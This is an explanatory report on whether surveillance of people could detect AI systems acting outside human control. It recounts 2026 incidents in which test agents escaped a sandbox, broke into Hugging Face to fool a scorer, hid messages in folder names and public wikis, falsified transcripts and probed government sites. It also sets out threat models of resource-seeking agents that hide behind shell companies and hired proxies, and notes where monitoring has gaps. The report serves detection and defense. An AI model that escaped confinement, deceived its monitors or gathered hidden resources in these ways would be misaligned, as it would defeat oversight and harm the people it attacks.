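# Detecting an AI adversary with surveillance built to track people

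## What surveillance of people records, and what an AI adversary is

An AI adversary is an AI system that pursues harmful ends without a human directing it. Police and intelligence agencies look for dangerous people using records they hold or can demand, such as camera footage, phone logs, intercepted messages and bank reports. Most of this is identity-based surveillance, which ties each observation to one human body or one legal identity. An AI has neither, but it could act through rented computers, companies, cryptocurrency and hired strangers. A government that wants warning of such a system has to work out how much of the AI's activity existing records would show, and what it would have to build to see the rest.

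### How surveillance identifies people

Face recognition software links camera footage to named people. It converts each face to a string of numbers and compares it with others in a gallery, such as passport photographs or police mugshots. If the match is close enough, the software links the person's name to the place and time of the footage. Number-plate readers similarly link a car's location at a given time to its registered keeper. If the gallery has no picture of the person, an investigator can still follow the unnamed face from one camera to the next, but face recognition can't track something that has no face.

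Mobile phones produce records automatically. A network must track roughly where a phone is to route calls to it, and operators log calls and data sessions along with the mast that handled them. Each log includes a number from the SIM card and another from the handset. The SIM number links the log to a subscriber, whose name operators in many countries must check. Apps record positions more precisely, and data brokers sell these records under an advertising identifier. The records often identify the phone's owner even without a name, because few people share both a home and a workplace. Analysts use the term "pattern-of-life analysis" for inferring who someone is, or what they are doing, from routine movements and activity times.

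An agency that intercepts communications cannot read everything that crosses a cable, so it searches for selectors, which are identifiers such as phone numbers or email addresses. It may collect the content of messages or only records of who contacted whom and when. Those records are used in link analysis, which finds the members and leaders of a network from records of who contacts, pays or meets whom. A selector is tied to an account and only indirectly to a body, so interception depends less on human anatomy than a camera does. An AI can hold an email account, but the agency still needs a reason to examine that account among billions, and the reason is usually a person it already suspects.

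Banks do part of the state's surveillance. They check customers' identities before opening an account (known as "know your customer" checks), and they must report transactions they suspect involve crime. In the United States they also report cash transactions above $10,000. The reports are linked to the account holder. If the holder is a company, the bank tries to identify the beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls it. Many cryptocurrency exchanges have similar duties. A wallet that someone runs on their own computer requires no name, although on most blockchains anyone can read the payments it makes.

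Informants are the oldest method, and the best placed to reveal what people intend before they act. A gang member or company employee tells an officer what others are planning, and the officer keeps a file on the people the informant has met or dealt with. This works only if several people are involved in the plan and one of them understands enough of it to give the officer useful information.

Agencies increasingly combine these sources automatically. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in November 2026 and focused on Britain, concluded that intelligence agencies can probably use AI to map relationships, track and predict movement, and identify targets. The group inferred this from leaks, procurement requests and public statements, so it is evidence of likely use but not much evidence of how well the tools work. Even a very good tool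 of this kind would be analysing people's movements and relationships.

### An AI adversary and a human with an AI

The systems at issue are mostly AI agents, which are models connected to tools that let them run code, browse, send messages or spend money over many steps without a person approving each one. The definition of an AI adversary depends on what such a system does and leaves its motives open, because people dispute the motives even when they agree on the facts. In July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Headlines described it as rogue. Alan Woodward, an expert consulted by Scientific American, denied that it had really run amok, and the magazine described an agent pursuing a cybersecurity test far beyond what the researchers intended. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026)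 also objected to the word as an unhelpful anthropomorphism.

Detecting such a system doesn't require settling most of that argument. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how open sources might reveal AI systems outside human control, applies the vocabulary of threat intelligence to AI but disclaims any view about machine intentions. It does so because nobody can interview a rogue AI or debrief its associates, and analysts have only the computers it uses, the actions it takes and the effects on its targets. The log of a break-in looks the same whether the system wants a test score or is protecting its own operation. Motive does help analysts guess what the system will do next, since one that wants a test score may stop once it has it, while one that is protecting its own operation may not.

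Human misuse of AI is different from an AI adversary, and Bollinger and colleagues exclude it from their study. When a fraudster has a chatbot write letters, or a state's hackers run agents against a foreign ministry, the AI is a tool. A person chose the victim and expects to benefit. That person has a face, a phone and probably a bank account, so every method described above can be used to look for them.

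An AI adversary may also be connected to people, but in different ways from a human adversary. Its developer trained it and a customer may have started it, but neither wanted what it then did. It may also use human proxies, who carry out tasks for it, knowingly or not. In espionage and organised crime, an investigator who catches a courier works up to the handler who recruits, instructs and pays the courier. With an AI adversary, the handler may be the AI itself, and the messages and payments may lead to an account that no person controls.

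The line between an AI adversary and a person using AI is not always sharp. OpenAI's staff set the task that led to the Hugging Face break-in, but the case falls on the AI side because no one had specifically authorised the actions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) treats that point as crucial to this and similar incidents that summer. A stolen model could fall on either side, depending on whether the thief is still directing it. The first evidence may not show which kind of adversary is responsible. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous attack, and OpenAI disclosed only days later that its own models were responsible, according to *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Until then, an outsider could reasonably have suspected a criminal group with good software.

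Loss of control is the wider term for when the people responsible for an AI can no longer reliably constrain or stop it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, compared definitions and found that the International AI Safety Report limits the term to cases with no clear path to regaining control, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible. The broader definition is more useful for detection, because an alarm is useful only if somebody can still act on it.

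Stix and colleagues grade scenarios by severity and by how hard it is to interrupt the harm. "Deviation" covers events that do some harm but fall below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level emergencies. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and extremely severe, up to human extinction. The events of 2026 belong near the bottom of such scales. The Institute for Security and Technology put three of them at Level 2 on its own scale, which runs from 0 to 5.

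### Four types of rogue activity

By October 2026, "rogue AI" had become a headline phrase for several different events. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 9 October 2026) separated four: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Sourbut judged that the first two had already happened and that the other two remained hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby".

Breaking in is unauthorised access to a computer system, through a technical flaw or by tricking a person. Human criminals do it every day, and Sourbut puts the cost in the trillions of dollars a year. Companies already employ people to detect it. Existing defences are better prepared for breaking in than for the other three types, because an intrusion alarm works the same way whether the intruder is a person or an AI.

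Breaking out means leaving the environment in which developers meant to confine a system, typically a sandbox, a computer set apart for testing. News reports often mention breaking out and attacking together, but an agent whose testers have given it internet access can attack a real company without breaking out. This difference explains some confusing counts from August 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology wrote of several incidents in which a model "broke through the boundaries" set for it, while Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* found that only the Hugging Face case involved breaking out. They can both be right if the boundaries include limits on what a model is permitted to do as well as the sandbox that confines it.

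In a full escape, the system would keep running where its developer cannot switch it off. Platformer's *a big week for ai denialism* described the possibility as a model copying out its weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, and setting itself up elsewhere on the internet. Insider infiltration has a longer history among humans. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, defines an insider as someone who has trusted access to valuable things and betrays that trust, and extends the idea to AI systems that take over employees' work.

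"Hypothetical" here has to mean that nobody had found a case. Break-ins have victims who may notice, and a breakout leaves traces on the developer's own machines. A model running quietly on rented hardware would have no obvious victim, and after a while its developer would not be in a position to see it. The lack of known cases is therefore weaker evidence against full escape than it would be against break-ins.

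### Two threat models

Sourbut's types classify events. To know where to look, a defender also needs a threat model, which describes what an adversary can do and what it needs in order to do it. Bollinger and colleagues developed two threat models from a literature review and 14 expert interviews. They used the Diamond Model, a cybersecurity scheme that describes an intrusion by its adversary, capability, infrastructure and victim.

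Their power-seeking agent escapes its developer's control and causes significant harm as a side effect of accumulating computing power, money or labour. In their scenario, an agent inside an AI laboratory obtains extra computing capacity through requests that look legitimate and copies its weights to outside cloud servers. By the time researchers notice the unusual consumption and try to isolate it, several copies are running elsewhere and the agent is using cryptocurrency to pay for more. Because the agent has to get resources from the outside world, it leaves traces there, such as cloud accounts, network traffic and bills.

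An agent may not need its own weights. It could do its reasoning on a model run by an inference provider, a company that runs AI models on its own computers and sells access to them, usually through an API (an interface by which one program sends requests to another). Bollinger and colleagues therefore expect the useful evidence to shift from stolen weights towards patterns of API use. They estimate that a highly active agent might generate 5 million tokens (word fragments) a day at a cost of about $75, which a bank is unlikely to flag. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run without its developer, there may be no provider with a log.

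Much of intelligence work consists of finding a human adversary's associates. A power-seeking agent has no associates in the ordinary sense. Bollinger and colleagues suggest its lineage as a partial substitute, meaning the laboratory that built it and the setting in which it first ran, though this connection weakens as the agent acquires its own infrastructure. Speed is another difficulty, because a campaign that would take people weeks might take an agent hours.

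In their other model, institutional compromise, an organisation gives an AI agent access to powerful systems, and the agent exploits or mishandles that access rather than escaping. In their example, a defence ministry installs an AI to run military supply chains. The system optimises for efficiency, reroutes supplies on its own assessments and gives explanations that satisfy whoever asks. It uses only the access it was given. Over six months the ministry comes to depend on it, and the weakness shows only in combat, when forward positions run short of supplies. Bollinger and colleagues see a small-scale version in a December 2025 incident at Amazon's cloud business, where a coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

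This resembles the insider on Sourbut's list, except that the agent does not have to betray anyone; it may simply be doing too well at the wrong measure. The evidence is in routine changes, such as purchasing that shifts towards fewer suppliers or contracts that gradually widen the system's remit, and somebody has to judge whether the institution wanted them. Cameras, phone logs and bank reports are almost no help, because no stranger has entered and no employee has done anything odd. If the system starts to obtain outside resources without permission, it begins to leave the same traces as a power-seeking agent.

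Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that institutional compromise required no new capability, and they suggested giving it more weight in near-term detection work. They also wrote that no loss-of-control incident had been confirmed, but that was out of date after the July disclosures that OpenAI's models had left a test environment and broken into a real company's systems. Those disclosures make the power-seeking agent more plausible than it looked in June. However, Transformer noted that all the incidents reported by August arose during tests of cyber capabilities. The disclosures also did not include the sustained accumulation of resources that defines such an agent.

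### What a defender needs to know

Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI capabilities. Whether surveillance of people could narrow that gap depends on which observations would differ if an AI adversary were active, and whether anyone collects them.

An indicator is an observation that is more likely if an AI adversary is active than if it is not. Many striking facts about AI agents make poor indicators. An account that works through the night without a pause might belong to an AI adversary, but it might equally belong to an ordinary program that a company runs around the clock. The experts whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed warned that a rogue agent's use of computing power would be hard to tell from legitimate automated traffic. Detection is also harder when the base rate,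 the share of everything examined that is actually the thing sought, is low. When nearly every automated account is harmless, even a fairly good indicator will mostly point to harmless ones.

Collecting evidence of an AI adversary is a separate problem. Identity-based surveillance may still catch the adversary at a physical touchpoint, a moment when it needs a person, object or place in the physical world to carry out its plan. Between such moments, cloud companies and inference providers are likely to hold the best evidence, but Bollinger and colleagues point out that these are not the organisations that currently monitor for AI safety risks.

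## How AI agents acting outside control were found in 2026

During 2026, AI agents under test repeatedly acted on computers their developers had not meant them to access. In several cases, records show both when the activity began and when somebody noticed it, so these cases can be used to test detection. Detection took from a day to several months, and people did not always stop the agents after an early alert.

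### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards so the results would reflect the models' full ability, and it had blocked direct access to the internet. The agents could still install software through Artifactory, a package store OpenAI ran inside its research network. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for another way to pass.

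OpenAI ran the agents in separate sandboxes, but the agents found they could leave one another messages in Artifactory by creating folders with the messages as their names. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

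The agents reached the public internet on 8 July, and two days later one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. Early on Saturday 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset built to extract secrets from Hugging Face's servers. By that afternoon, agents were running commands on the servers. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

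Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, two to five days after it began. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, puts the detection earlier that week. The company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and it discovered the compromise when several of those alerts fitted together. It then used other AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and reconstructed the attack in hours rather than the usual days. Safety filters on the commercial models it tried first blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used an open-weight model on its own machines instead.

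Hugging Face could tell from the log that the intruder was an autonomous system, because many thousands of actions had come from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. It did not know which model was responsible, and considered both a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed and an open-weight model. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

OpenAI did not know its own agents were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity by machine accounts in the research network. Agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure had triggered the alert in a separate episode, and at first nobody connected it with the intrusion at Hugging Face.

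Stolen credentials linked the two companies' investigations on 20 July. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service, and they warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with its intruder. Its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account. Each company had part of the evidence, but they didn't compare it until nine days after the first intrusion. This could have taken longer if the agents had not set off an alarm somewhere else.

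### Earlier alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before the break-in. The first message between agents dates from 12 May, when one asked whether any other had a file it needed. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a day after agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory, a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which respond. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym agents and learned that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

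It continued until the agents' traffic knocked out Artifactory late on 4 July. When responders then found that agents had taken control of the service, they shut it down. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day. The leaders of incident response had not understood that the agents were communicating, or why that mattered.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. In June, at least, the tool worked and the responders found the right cause, but they misjudged it as harmless. A port sweep is easy to dismiss during a hacking test because hacking is expected.

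OpenAI has since expanded chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible because the agents wrote openly about trying to deceive the scorer, but OpenAI made it already knowing what to look for. An alert also helps only if the person who receives it stops the run. On 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the ExploitGym runs. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

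The same method may work less well on newer models. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of its next model, Astra, reveals substantially less about potential misbehaviour.

Wijk and colleagues had a dump of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which are better records than most outside investigators get, but they warned that these missed a small part of the activity. The transcripts were so long that the team had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They could not explain why many of the attacking agents stopped early on 12 July. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which left out the May message boards and the attack on its own systems that continued after 13 July.

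They also found that the agents had worked on falsifying the transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined, an agent had in places run a different command from the one shown. All the examples were small. OpenAI reported that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its monitors read. Both findings can be true if the log accurately recorded a misleading command, but then an intact log can still give a false account of what an agent did.

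### The German wiki

While some agents were exchanging notes inside OpenAI's network, others were doing so in public on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. The wiki had seen only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. Willison (2026) gives the timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Agents began posting lists of links on 24 May. On 2 June a moderator noticed and removed what looked like spam. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, mostly to share answers to timed research questions. When the moderator started deleting pages in alphabetical order, the agents made backup copies under names beginning with ZZZ. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst on 1 and 2 July.

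The moderator had noticed within nine days, but the public accounts don't suggest that this led anyone to look for an AI developer. The agents were not recognised until late August. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by Seetharaman and Satter for Reuters, reported on 4 September that a small group of researchers had found the posts. The group included Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader. They had been searching the internet for unauthorised agents since the Hugging Face attack.

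The researchers began their search by considering what a restricted agent could still do. Developers often let agents read web pages but not post to them, and some old websites accept edits through the kind of request that normally only fetches a page. The researchers asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, which types of software had this weakness. Its list included early wikis and the program that DseWiki runs on.

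Most of the evidence was on the wiki's edit pages. The researchers found more than 15,000 edits by agents, while Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-chosen names. The speed of posting suggested that software was writing the messages, and the narrow technical questions resembled those AI companies use in tests. About half the accounts had names such as "OpenAIResearcher". Public server logs showed that much of the traffic came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses.

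None of this was conclusive, because anyone can choose a username and Azure has many customers. Stronger evidence came from the same logs, which showed that OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the wiki. OpenAI confirmed the incident after the Reuters story appeared.

It is still unclear when OpenAI first knew about the activity, and the company has not given a date. Reuters' sources said officials had learned of the wiki weeks before the story. But Nolan reported that the agents stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the site, and the researchers inferred that staff had found the activity and shut it down. If they are right, somebody at OpenAI may have known in June. The agents might also have stopped because their test was over.

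The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI but would not say when. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or two days for the most severe. The Commission may therefore have known about the wiki before the public did.

### Other message boards

Other people found more sites within hours of the researchers publishing their data. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to an AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes how he and other volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of the finds consisted of only a handful of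 posts, and the volunteers could not link most of the sites to any company.

*OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, a Reuters report by Satter and Seetharaman, compares the work of six sets of investigators. Many searched for text from the German wiki that also appeared on other sites at about the same time. Others matched usernames or looked for agents working on the same obscure questions, such as cancer rates in Iowa. All the investigators Reuters spoke to agreed that the agents had used more than ten further sites, including link shorteners run by two universities. Their exact counts differed, with Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI finding 18 and Von Arx's group finding 23.

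These searches could find only agents that resembled those already known. They would have missed a group that used other names, worked on other questions or posted nothing in public. Von Arx said of the total, "We have no idea how much is out there."

### Government websites and a 48-hour investigation

Some of the agents had done more than post messages. Over a weekend in late September, the security company Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours investigating reports that OpenAI agents had targeted the Australian government and other organisations between March and September. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) describes what the team could establish from public data, without access to OpenAI's logs or those of the targeted sites.

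They drew on three main sources. The first was messages that other researchers had saved from the German wiki. In one, from 21 June, an agent asked for exact prescription figures from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, and for ways to retrieve them. A wiki administrator later deleted the page, so the message survives only because somebody had copied it. The second was Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive, which had kept dated copies of requests to several of the targeted sites.

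The third was urlquery, a service that opens a suspicious link in its own browser and publishes a report of what happened. The agents got round their restrictions by writing small programs to fetch data from other websites, having urlquery's browser run them, and reading the results in the published report. This gave them much of the freedom of an ordinary web browser, but the reports, which nobody had designed for watching AI agents, also left a public record of what the agents had looked at.

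The agents seem to have begun with ordinary research. Majid and colleagues found searches for Australian health statistics, United Nations trade figures and American university data, possibly as part of a test. When the agents had trouble getting the data, some turned to methods that attackers use. They reached a pre-production copy of the Australian institute's website, which staff use to test changes before they go live, and extracted prescription data from it. As far as the investigators know, the data was already public. The investigators saw similar activity at test sites belonging to the UN's trade and development body and two providers of statistics.

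Agents also tried to get material that was not public. On 17 June an agent sent the US Department of Education's civil rights database a request worded so that a badly protected system would return more records than it should. The research group Transluce had already reported that attempt. On 19 June agents looked for exposed configuration files and a backup of server code at Climate Reanalyzer, a climate data site. Majid and colleagues found no evidence that any of these attempts worked. They also found that agents had probed sites belonging to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic.

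The missing records matter most for deciding whether the agents obtained anything sensitive. Some of the agents' methods left records erased or inaccessible, and Majid and colleagues concluded that they could not rule this out from public information alone. One program they reconstructed displayed its results on the page that urlquery recorded, but also sent them in pieces to another web service, whose logs outsiders cannot normally read. The agents also tried to register accounts using disposable email addresses, and the contents of those mailboxes are not public either. The targeted organisations could settle some of the doubt by checking what their own servers sent back.

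Attribution was weaker for some of the North American sites. Euronews' *Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government* (2026) describes a range of aggressive attempts to collect data and test for vulnerabilities. Public records showed that AI agents were probing government websites, and the evidence pointed to agents from both Google and OpenAI, but the researchers could not say with confidence who was responsible.

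### Who noticed, and from which records

The table measures each delay from the earliest relevant activity that investigators have dated.

| Incident | First detector | Record used | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exchange messages inside OpenAI's network, from 12 May | OpenAI research staff | Not stated | About two weeks; activity continued |
| Agents take over Artifactory, 26 June | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Network alert for a port sweep | One day to the alert, nine to the shutdown |
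| Break-in at Hugging Face, from 11 July | Hugging Face | Security alerts sorted by a language model | Two to five days; nine to identify OpenAI's agents |
| German wiki, from 24 May | A moderator, who treated it as spam; later, outside researchers | Wiki edits, then server logs | Nine days as spam; about three months as AI activity |
| Other wikis and text-sharing sites, May to July | Outside researchers and volunteers | Text and usernames matching the German wiki | Roughly two to four months |
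| Australian, US and other public websites, March to September | Outside researchers | Saved wiki posts, public scan reports, a web archive | Up to about six months |

No published account attributes any of these discoveries to a camera, a phone record, an intercepted message or a bank report. State surveillance could still have played a part, since an intelligence agency that had spotted the agents might well have kept quiet. But the public evidence, which is almost entirely records about computers, is enough to explain how each group was found.

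Observing people helped in limited ways. The visits by OpenAI employees helped link the wiki to the company, and insiders told Reuters that officials had known about it, much as an informant might tell the police. Both kinds of evidence depended on a company having staff who knew something, so neither would exist for an AI that had been running on its own for months.

The incidents are also a poor test of bank reporting and of police surveillance of people working for the agents. The agents worked on their developer's computers or other people's, and used free services and leaked credentials. None of the accounts describes them renting servers with their own money or hiring anyone, so there were no payments for banks to report or helpers for the police to follow.

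These agents were easier to catch than a careful AI adversary would be. They were running in tests, where a developer kept logs and could switch the agents off. Many put OpenAI's name in their usernames, and one group drew attention to itself by crashing the server it depended on. Some discussed how to avoid detection, but OpenAI found that the agents in its network had mostly been trying to fool automatic graders and had made little effort to deceive human reviewers.

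Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed break-ins by their models during testing, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions dozens more incidents of agent misbehaviour that METR had documented across the major AI companies. All of these cases were detected, so the delays in the table don't show how long an undetected agent might last.

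## Listing what an AI adversary must do and who holds the records

The agents that investigators traced in 2026 needed data and somewhere to share answers, and they left records when they sent requests to other people's servers and edited a wiki. An AI adversary with bigger plans would also need money, and perhaps staff, and getting those would create records too. A coverage audit lists everything such an adversary has to obtain. For each item, the defender notes what record it creates, who holds the record, how long they keep it, and whether surveillance of people would pick it up.

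An agency could instead start from the tools it owns and ask what each might reveal about an AI. It would probably find some use for all of them, but it could still miss something the AI needs that none of them monitors.

### What an AI needs to keep running

In autumn 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an account of these needs, *Sovereign Agents*, by Ben Hayum, Janet Egan and Caleb Withers. Among agents that run outside human control, the report distinguishes persistent agents, which pursue a fixed goal, from sovereign agents, which pursue their own survival indefinitely. *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post by an AI agent that scored itself against the report, lists seven capabilities. Sustaining hosting (keeping a model and a computer to run it on) and evolving directives (changing its own goals) make up "minimal sovereignty".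 The other five are acquiring resources, growing a distributed population, coordinating agents, resisting shutdown and self-improvement.

Only some of these leave records that an outsider could find. An agent might change its goals by editing a file in its own memory. Resistance to shutdown may not show until somebody tries to shut the agent down. Hosting is different because the agent has to run on a physical computer, and somebody pays for the electricity. *'Sovereign AI agents' could evade every kill switch and threaten national security* (Euronews, 2026) describes the worry as agents that never stop running. Such an agent uses a computer continuously, which gives a defender many chances to notice it, whereas a persistent agent may finish its task and go quiet before anyone looks.

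An agent can get hosting in two ways. If it sends its reasoning to an inference provider, the provider holds billing details and a log of requests. Bollinger and colleagues note that customers can currently get this access under a pseudonym, so the log may not lead to a name. If the agent runs its own copy of a model, it needs suitable computers. A cloud company that rents them out holds a contract and a login history. If the agent uses local machines instead, outsiders can see less, because the remaining records are with whoever sold the machines and whoever supplies the power and internet connection.

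The agent may also need money for hosting, and email addresses, phone numbers or a company to open accounts with. To carry out plans in the physical world, it needs goods and people to handle them. Banks, messaging companies, job sites and couriers hold records of this activity.

The hardest part of the audit to fill in is often how long each holder keeps its records. International standards against money laundering require banks and exchanges to keep records for at least five years. Britain can order telecoms companies to keep logs of who contacted whom for up to 12 months. Inference providers have mostly set their own periods, and several large ones have by default deleted API prompts and replies after about 30 days. Researchers took about three months to recognise the agents on the German wiki, so if those agents had belonged to an ordinary API customer, a provider with a 30-day limit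 would have deleted the first prompts long before anyone asked for them.

### The Diamond Model

An investigator who knows which records exist still has to get from one to another. The Diamond Model of intrusion analysis, which Sergio Caltagirone and colleagues published in 2013, is a method for doing this. It breaks a cyberattack into events. In each event, an adversary uses a capability, such as malicious software, over some infrastructure, such as a rented server, against a victim. Analysts draw these four features as the corners of a diamond and use what they know about one to find the others. For example, a company finds malicious software on a laptop and sees that it sends data to a particular server. The hosting company's records may then show who rented the server, and the server's traffic may reveal other victims.

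Bollinger and colleagues chose this model for rogue AI partly because analysts can use it when they know only some of the corners. Many security analysts already know it.

In Bollinger and colleagues' profile of a power-seeking agent, the adversary is a model and any copies that share its weights and goals. Its capability grows as it gets more computing power. Its infrastructure includes API access, cloud machines, payment accounts and stored memory. Its victims are incidental because it takes resources wherever it can find them, first from the laboratory that built it, then from cloud companies, and eventually at the public's expense. Bollinger and colleagues consider infrastructure the most promising place to look, provided the analyst has access to the right data.

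The model works least well at its adversary corner. Analysts can often infer a human hacker's intentions from ideology or motive, but an AI's depend on training that outsiders may not be able to examine. An AI's speed and its lack of associates add to the difficulty. The model also assumes that an intrusion proceeds in sequence, whereas an agent could work on several parts of it at once.

In an institutional compromise, an organisation gives an agent its access. Everyone already knows which system is operating, and its infrastructure belongs to the victim, so tracing a server to its owner would only lead the analyst back to the organisation that asked for help.

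The Diamond Model also helps investigators classify human proxies correctly. When police trace a server contract to a named person, they normally treat that person as the adversary or someone close to it. If an AI hired the person to sign the contract, the person is part of the AI's infrastructure, and police still have to trace the AI.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose a small business started an AI agent to do market research and then stopped supervising it. The agent now pursues a harmful project that nobody gave it. It reasons using models from two inference providers, with an account at each. It rents a cluster, a group of connected computers, in the name of Ostrel Ltd, an invented company. It keeps its money in a wallet of stablecoins, cryptocurrency designed to hold the value of an ordinary currency such as the dollar. It has hired people online to serve as Ostrel's registered director,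 work as a freelance technician, and collect parcels of computer equipment. None of the three knows that their employer is an AI.

The table is a coverage audit of this case. It uses typical retention periods, but in a real audit the defender would ask each record holder for its actual period.

| Need | Record | Holder | How long they keep it | Would surveillance of people see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
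| Model access | Two accounts, with payments and request logs | Two inference providers | Prompts often about a month; bills for years | No |
| Computers | Ostrel's contract, logins and network traffic | Cloud company | Contract for years; logs for weeks or months | Only the director's name |
| Money held in stablecoins | Transfers between wallets | Anyone with a copy of the blockchain | Permanently | No |
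| Ordinary money | Conversion from stablecoins | Exchange or bank | At least five years in most countries | Yes, under the name of whoever converts it |
| Accounts | Company filings and identity checks | Company registry, cloud company | Usually years | Yes, as far as the director |
| Communications | Messages to the three workers | Messaging companies, the workers' phones | Varies widely | Only if a worker is already a suspect |
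| Human labour | Job adverts, contracts and wages | Job sites, banks, the workers | Wage payments for years; adverts vary | Yes, as ordinary work |
| Physical goods | Orders, deliveries and camera footage | Sellers, couriers, owners of premises | Orders for years; footage often about a month | Yes, the person collecting |

In this case, surveillance of people reaches only the three workers. A camera might film the parcel collector every week, and a bank might know exactly what the director earns. But the workers are real people with ordinary histories, and little connects them except Ostrel, so the police have no particular reason to look at them. This surveillance yields nothing for the rows on model access and stablecoins, and only the director's name for the row on computers, although the models and computers are the closest things to the AI itself.

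Each company also sees only part of the case. A very active agent might spend $75 a day, which is what Bollinger and colleagues estimate for such a system. If it split that evenly between the two inference providers, it would spend about $1,100 a month with each, much like a small software firm, and neither provider could see its account with the other. The cloud company could see more, because Ostrel's cluster sends traffic to both providers. Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees had more confidence in this kind of traffic than in any other lead, although many ordinary businesses would produce it too.

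### Records that nobody examines

Every row of the table contains a record, but a record gives no warning unless somebody examines it in time to act. Bollinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers had an AI agent develop an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store for about $1,000. The agent once made up a phone number when it could have asked its operators for the right one. The evidence was in the logs, but the researchers noticed it only when they analysed the logs afterwards, even though they were studying that agent. A cloud company has much less reason to examine what Ostrel's cluster is doing, as long as Ostrel pays its bills.

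The defender should therefore also note in each row whether anyone can lawfully obtain the record, who routinely examines it, and whom they would tell. The answers can greatly change how feasible detection is. Bollinger and colleagues rate the feasibility of spotting an AI's unexpected connections or copies on outside infrastructure as low, but as high for someone with regulatory access, even though the activity leaves the same traces in both cases.

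Even a record that somebody examines may not cover this adversary. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, analysed more than 183,000 chatbot conversations that users had shared publicly and, according to Bollinger and colleagues, found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. Shared conversations are useful for monitoring AI systems that people talk to, because a user who sees something odd may post it. Ostrel's agent has no user to do that. One of its workers might post a strange message from their employer, but would probably not think of it as a conversation with a chatbot.

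### Needs an adversary can do without

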